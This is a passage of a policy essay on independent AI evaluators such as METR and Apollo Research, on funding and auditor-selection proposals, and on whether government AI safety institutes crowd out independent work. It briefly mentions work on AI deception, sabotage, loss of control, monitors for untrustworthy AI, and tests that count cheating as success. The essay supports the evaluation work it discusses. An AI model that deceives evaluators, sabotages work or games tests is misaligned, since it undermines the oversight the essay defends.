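Every arrangement so far is flawed because it lets the company choose its own evaluator. Garcia and Siegel Singh designed their clearinghouse mainly to remove that choice. They compare AI unfavourably with cars, toys, aircraft and medicines, whose makers cannot simply certify their own products as safe.

Their proposed Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse would be a federal body that does three jobs:

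- It would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, under direct government oversight.
- It would collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and use the money to support auditors, including new firms.
- It would assign an auditor to each audit, so that a developer could not shop around for a friendly one.

The fees would go to the clearinghouse, so an auditor who upset one developer would not lose its main customer. The closest existing model is the auditing of public companies, where an independent board with government oversight accredits the accountants.

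The paper argues against relying on a stronger agency alone, on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have reduced federal agencies' expertise and independence and exposed them to more partisan influence. The US centre's experience in 2026 supports the point about partisan influence. But the proposed clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and a White House that wanted lenient audits could pressure the officials who accredit and assign the auditors. Such pressure would probably be harder to apply to many private firms than to one small centre, but it would still be possible.

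Letting companies opt in is a larger weakness, because a developer that expects a bad audit can stay out. The Great American AI Act draft would make audits compulsory for the largest developers but let each one hire its own auditor from a licensed list. A law that made audits compulsory and assigned auditors neutrally would fix both problems, and neither proposal rules this out.

AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, is a more modest effort that doesn't require an act of Congress. It sets out minimum conditions for evaluators' work, and Transluce will use it to document the terms of its pilot. If enough evaluators do the same, readers could compare how much freedom each company gave its evaluators. The standard is voluntary, so it will have failed if a company can refuse its terms and still find a willing evaluator.

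### Thin funding and private knowledge

Donations pay for much of this work, and the sums are small. In November 2025, METR said its main workstreams could each make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 (METR, 2025). That is half of what Congress gives the US centre each year and about one-seventeenth of the British institute's budget. The Federation of American Scientists wants industry to pay fees, partly because new auditing firms need a steadier income.

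Refusing payment only partly protects an evaluator's independence. METR took no money from Anthropic for its November assessment, but it used free computing credits from the company and needs Anthropic's permission to be in the building. METR warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

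An evaluator with good access can also become less free to speak publicly. In February, METR (2026) described its confidentiality rules, which have six levels and cover unreleased models as well as its relations with companies, policy work and funding. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer's model they are testing, and they use code names. Such rules are sensible, since one leak could end METR's access, but they also mean that its policy staff may not know about a danger its testers have found.

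### Why evaluators cannot replace the state

Gyges (2026), the bluntest critic of the Anthropic arrangement, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. METR had already disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules that apply to accountants would probably require METR to withdraw.

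He wrote in September, before METR had published anything from its new position. METR's November review partly answers his complaint, because it contradicted Anthropic on a matter the company cares about. But he was right about authority, as Anthropic showed when it dropped the check on computing power.

The evaluators mostly agree that their work has limits. Transluce says embedded assessments "cannot supplant" other kinds of accountability. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these assessments may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

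Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, objects to the idea of "verifying" safety at this stage. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the companies' claims are too vague to verify, and that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge it. This would also expose an evaluator who was too friendly. METR's report from inside Anthropic, published six weeks later, fell well short of that ideal, though not by METR's choice. Cotra also thinks that lasting safety will probably require shared technical standards, which no nonprofit can enforce across the whole industry and internationally.

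Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Governments should welcome the ideas but would be unwise to let a company under evaluation set the terms.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's November report, but the company declined on commercial grounds. On 4 December Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that reasons for not publishing the evidence do not justify withholding it from a committee that has to judge the risks to the country. METR's staff have seen the evidence, but their private agreement with Anthropic does not let them share it freely.

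## Do the institutes crowd out independent work?

METR and the other independent evaluators are small, depend largely on donations and work inside companies that can end their access. A government institute with a much bigger budget could crowd out their work, causing them to do less of it, or crowd it in, causing them to do more. The danger is greatest if an institute displaces independent work on catastrophic risk and then turns to other subjects, because less work on that risk may then get done than if the institute had never existed.

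An institute could crowd out independent work in four ways. It could hire staff from independent groups, donors could decide that the government is already doing the work, companies could give access to only one outside tester, and lawmakers could treat having an institute as action enough. Nobody has published an estimate of the total effect.

### Staff

Britain's AI Security Institute says its 100 or more technical staff came from "industry, academic and nonprofit labs" but gives no breakdown. The breakdown matters because hiring a researcher from Google takes no one away from the nonprofits. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes the institute as having poached talent from Google DeepMind and other leading labs. Its best-known hires, Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung, came from DeepMind and OpenAI respectively. The clearest loss to an independent group was Paul Christiano, who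 became the US institute's head of safety. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR grew.

Even when an institute hires from a nonprofit, it displaces little independent work if the nonprofit can find an equally good replacement. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that safety organisations were turning away too many able applicants. If he is right, an institute that hires a junior researcher mostly adds a job to a field that had too few.

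Senior researchers are much scarcer. In 2026 Irving and members of the institute's alignment team set up a nonprofit with researchers from Timaeus, another alignment group. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* acknowledges that the field lacks experienced people to start new teams, and that the nonprofit may worsen the shortage by recruiting them. The founders want 40 to 80 staff within two years and $100–150 million in initial funding, which is more than the British institute spends in a year.

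Resolution is also the best example of staff moving the other way. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that when he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, and that he had been wrong. The founders are staying independent partly because it will be "easier to be loud from the outside" if they find only obstacles to alignment.

Others have left for nonprofits too. The Cooperative AI Foundation appointed Brigit Goebelbecker, who had worked on the institute's strategy for two years, as its first CEO (*CAIF Appoints First CEO*). Tom Reed, who worked on pre-deployment testing, went to the think tank GovAI and then to 80,000 Hours, where he hosts a podcast. These few examples don't show how common such moves are, and there are no public figures on how many departing staff join nonprofits and how many join the companies they used to test.

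### Donors

There is no survey of whether donors have given less because governments set up institutes, so the evidence must come from what donors did. Four AI companies and several philanthropies started a fund of more than $10 million for independent research in October 2023, a month before the first institutes. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says the forum, an industry body, took over the fund's management in 2025 when the previous administrator closed. The donors evidently kept the fund going after the institutes were founded, though they might have given more without them.

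The British institute pays a nonprofit, Arcadia Impact, to maintain Inspect Evals, a free collection of tests for AI models. In autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact asked for enough money to employ the equivalent of three full-time staff. According to Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, the institute's tight budget and a new requirement to pay VAT out of the contract cut the nonprofit's capacity from 1.5 staff to 1.2. The three-month contract was worth £53,000.

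Arcadia Impact then asked private donors for $50,000 and got it. Hobbhahn gave $10,000 and Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, gave the last $20,000. Neither assumed that government funding was enough. But both knew the field well, and a donor who follows it only through newspapers might easily conclude that an institute with tens of millions of pounds a year needs no donations.

The same case also shows a less obvious kind of displacement. Private donors paid $50,000 to maintain a tool that two governments use, and they could have spent that money on work no government would fund.

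### Access to models

In 2024, it looked as though governments might be replacing independent evaluators. A post on the blog AI Lab Watch, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, found that METR appeared to have had no special access to new models since it tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. The only recent pre-release model sharing its author knew of was between Google DeepMind and the British institute.

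The timing is evidence against displacement, though. METR's access had ended before any institute existed, and it resumed while the institutes were growing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by miclchen compiled with the help of an AI model, reports that OpenAI gave METR its o1 models before their release in September 2024 and an early version of GPT-5 four weeks before its launch in 2025. The table adds cases in which companies had to choose among testers.

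| Model | Government testers | Independent testers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute, about a week | Apollo Research, less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute, three working days; US centre, one week | Apollo Research, which gave no formal assessment |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK institute left out | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK institute | Apollo Research |

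The first two rows come from miclchen's list. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes findings by both testers of that model. Mythos 5.1 is the most useful case because METR tested it and the British institute did not receive it before release. Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that it was the first model Anthropic had not submitted to the institute before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model still cites external testing by METR, so METR's access did not depend on the institute's.

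The institutes and independent testers may still compete for testing time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that testers often share a single connection to the model with a usage cap, which prevents them from running large tests before release. If a government team with a large budget uses that connection, it could use up the allowance a nonprofit needs. Axios does not say whether government testers share it.

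Nearly all testers get too little time, which suggests that release schedules are a bigger problem than rivalry among testers. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests of systemic risk. The British institute had three for Opus 4.6. Apollo Research thought developing experiments for that model would take significant time, and chose not to give a formal verdict.

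National security tests displace nothing if, as the UK government argued in 2023, only governments can run them.

### Lawmakers

British ministers cite the institute as part of their answer when asked for a law on AI. In January 2026 Lord Hunt asked how the government planned to regulate superintelligent AI. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the institute helped identify emerging risks and that its findings would inform existing regulators (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Lord Clement-Jones reminded her that Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules, and that after 18 months there was not even a consultation. In July another peer asked about legislation, and the government again cited its "world-leading" institute (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence: Legislation*, 2026).

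This is weak evidence that the institute delayed a bill. Ministers also cited sector regulators and the Online Safety Act, and without an institute they would probably have relied on those more. Labour's wish to attract AI investment explains the delay at least as well.

Those who wanted more regulation also distinguished it from testing. The peer who asked in July objected that the institute cannot compel companies to engage with it. In November a Commons committee praised the institute's "invaluable work" but listed ten gaps in British AI law, including the lack of any power to obtain models, verify companies' claims independently or stop a release (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026)). Lord Hunt used the institute's own warning of a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" to argue for controls.

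The most direct example of a politician citing an institute while rejecting a law is California governor Gavin Newsom's veto of Senate Bill 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of large models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) mainly objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power instead of their risks. But he also wrote that any Californian approach had to be based on evidence, and cited the US AI Safety Institute's forthcoming guidance as an example of evidence-based work.

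The institute, which had $10 million a year, helped Newsom argue that better-founded work was under way, but his main objection to the bill would have applied without it. Eight months after the veto, Howard Lutnick rewrote the institute's mission, but the veto stood. California is now among the states with a law on frontier AI.

### Inspect and other shared tools

But the institutes have also made some work easier for others. The clearest example is Inspect, free software for building tests of AI models that the British institute released in May 2024. A researcher describes a task, including any tools the model may use, and Inspect runs it on different models, scores the results and keeps a log of what each model did. The tests in Inspect Evals run on Inspect.

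Economists would call this a public good, because one group's use leaves no less for others and no one has to pay to use it. Private groups tend to produce too few public goods, since each would bear the whole cost of something that benefits all of them.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says more than 50 people had contributed to Inspect when Inspect Evals appeared in 2024, and more than 240 by June 2026. By then, the Inspect Evals collection had grown from about 90 tests in September 2025 to more than 200. METR calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations and has built its own testing platform on it. The US centre based its version of the hacking benchmark Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals.

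Apollo Research had already written its own software and run tens of thousands of test samples on it. After a three-month trial, it switched to the institute's Inspect, partly to avoid duplicating effort, as it explains in *Apollo is adopting Inspect*. The institute did displace a piece of independent work, but the field gained because Apollo's engineers could spend their time looking for deception instead of maintaining basic software.

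Shared tools can be neglected because upkeep is dull and each user can leave it to somebody else. In autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact expected to have about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed just to answer bug reports and review changes promptly. Users at the institutes were repeating quality checks because they did not fully trust the tests.

The other risk is that METR and both governments could reach the same wrong answer, and take their agreement as confirmation, if a test in the collection wrongly counts cheating as success.

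Inspect would probably survive if the British institute lost interest. Its creator, J.J. Allaire, founded Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that now maintains it and other tools. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Meridian the development of Petri, which uses one AI model to test another for deception and similar faults. The British institute had used Petri in its sabotage study. Another London nonprofit maintains the collection of tests, according to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*.

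Grants also add to independent work, but by less than their headline total, because partners supplied part of the Alignment Project's money and some of them might have funded alignment research anyway. The programme is unlikely to run again in 2026, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

The hardest benefit to measure is the standing that government support gives alignment research. When Britain announced that programme, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* called it another endorsement of the problem's legitimacy. An academic may find it easier to justify a career in alignment once a government pays for it, but there are no figures on how many chose one for that reason. Irving recalls that when the institute began to study how to control untrustworthy AI systems, no developer had such defences. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors, though they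 had their own reasons to.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an institute has a budget of 60 million, in any currency, and spends half of it, 30 million, on catastrophic risk. Its grants and tools lead others to add a third of that amount, 10 million, but independent groups do 15 million less than they would have done without it. The net effect is the institute's own work, plus the work it induces, minus the work it displaces, or 30 + 10 − 15 = 25 million.

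Now the institute drifts, and catastrophic risk gets only a tenth of its budget. The result depends on what everyone else does.

| | Own work | Induced | Displaced | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the budget | 30 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| A tenth, and nobody adjusts | 6 | 2 | 15 | −7 |
| A tenth, and everybody adjusts in proportion | 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

If displacement stays at 15, the institute has to spend more than 18.75% of its budget on catastrophic risk to do more good than harm. At 18.75%, its own work (11.25) and the work it induces (3.75) equal the 15 it displaces.

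If others notice the drift, the institute's net effect never falls below zero, because donors return to the subject, researchers leave for groups that still work on it, and companies give their testing time to someone else. A partial response is enough. After the drift, the institute's own and induced work add up to 8, so the net effect becomes positive once displacement falls from 15 to below 8.

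Some groups can respond to an institute's shift in focus faster than others. A donor can change course at the next round of grants if the institute publishes enough about its work. A researcher who has spent two years on fraud may need time to catch up with work on loss of control. A legislature that turned down a bill may not return to the subject for years.

A gradual, unannounced shift in an institute's work is therefore more dangerous than a public one. When Peter Kyle dropped "safety" from the British institute's name, journalists and think tanks immediately asked what else had been dropped. If managers moved a few researchers at a time from biology to fraud, nobody would ask, and donors would go on believing that the state was still working on biology.

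A negative result would not be a reason to close the institute. The −7 compares the institute with a world in which it never existed, and closing it would not immediately bring back the people and projects it had displaced. Closure would recover at most 7, while restoring the original share would recover 32.

The example wrongly treats every unit of money as equally useful. Ten million spent on classified biology tests is not interchangeable with ten million spent on alignment theory. Outsiders may also be the only people who would do some of the displaced work, such as criticising the government.

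### Britain

The best argument that the British institute crowds out independent work is that having a respected institute may have made it easier for ministers to postpone the binding rules Labour promised. Those rules could have given outside testers a right of access and a steady income from the companies. If the institute did contribute to the delay, the loss could exceed anything it has given to nonprofits. The institute also attracts scarce senior researchers, which may leave fewer for independent groups.

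The institute probably adds more work on catastrophic risk than it displaces. Assuming it spends half of its £66 million on this, it would have to displace more than £33 million of independent work a year to reduce the total, even if it prompted no new work elsewhere. METR's main workstreams cost about $5 million each, so the institute would have to displace the equivalent of nearly nine of them every year. A field this small seems unlikely to have produced that much extra work. Independent groups also use the institute's software, test models alongside it and recruit its staff.

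Irving wrote that some of the institute's work is good because it happens inside government, and some is good because the institute resembles an independent research organisation full of talented people. Displacement is most likely in the second kind of work, which a nonprofit could do and Resolution now intends to do.

The institute could settle much of this question by publishing how much it spends on each type of risk, where its recruits worked before, and where its staff go when they leave. Companies could also publish how many days they gave each tester and how much use of the model they allowed.

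Two past events could also test this. If METR or Apollo Research got more time with new models when the White House interrupted the institute's access in September 2026, then testers do compete for access after all. The second test is whether anyone else took up the work on bias that the institute dropped in February 2025. Bias is not a catastrophic risk, but the answer would show how quickly donors and researchers respond when the state leaves a subject.

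### The United States

The American centre, with $10 million a year from Congress and 34 technical evaluators, is too small to displace much independent work by hiring or spending. At that size, it is also unlikely to have convinced many informed donors that the government's work is enough. Companies have not used it to exclude other evaluators either. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements with the centre when they gave independent evaluators deeper access in autumn 2026.

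The case for crowding out rests on secrecy and politics rather than size. The five companies that let the centre test their models account for most frontier development, according to The Next Web. A company can tell customers and legislators that the government has examined its model, but the centre publishes no report that would let them judge the result. That could weaken demand for independent tests with public findings. No company is publicly known to have refused an outside evaluator on those grounds.

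Newsom's veto shows that even a tiny body can influence an argument about legislation. The draft Great American AI Act would go further by expanding the centre and overriding many state laws. Its compulsory private audits would bring in independent work, but if Congress dropped the audits and kept the override, a federal office would displace rules that states had already passed.

Secrecy also makes it harder for donors to decide what to fund. They can read the British institute's posts and see that loss of control still gets attention, but they can't tell whether the American centre tests for it at all. They might therefore leave a gap they would have filled, or pay for tests that government staff have already run. The centre could make both mistakes less likely, without revealing any results, by publishing how many staff work on each risk. It is easier to check whether lawmakers treat the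 centre as a substitute for legislation. Researchers could count how often governors and legislators cite federal testing when they reject or weaken a bill, and see whether they stopped doing so after the reports on American models failed to appear.
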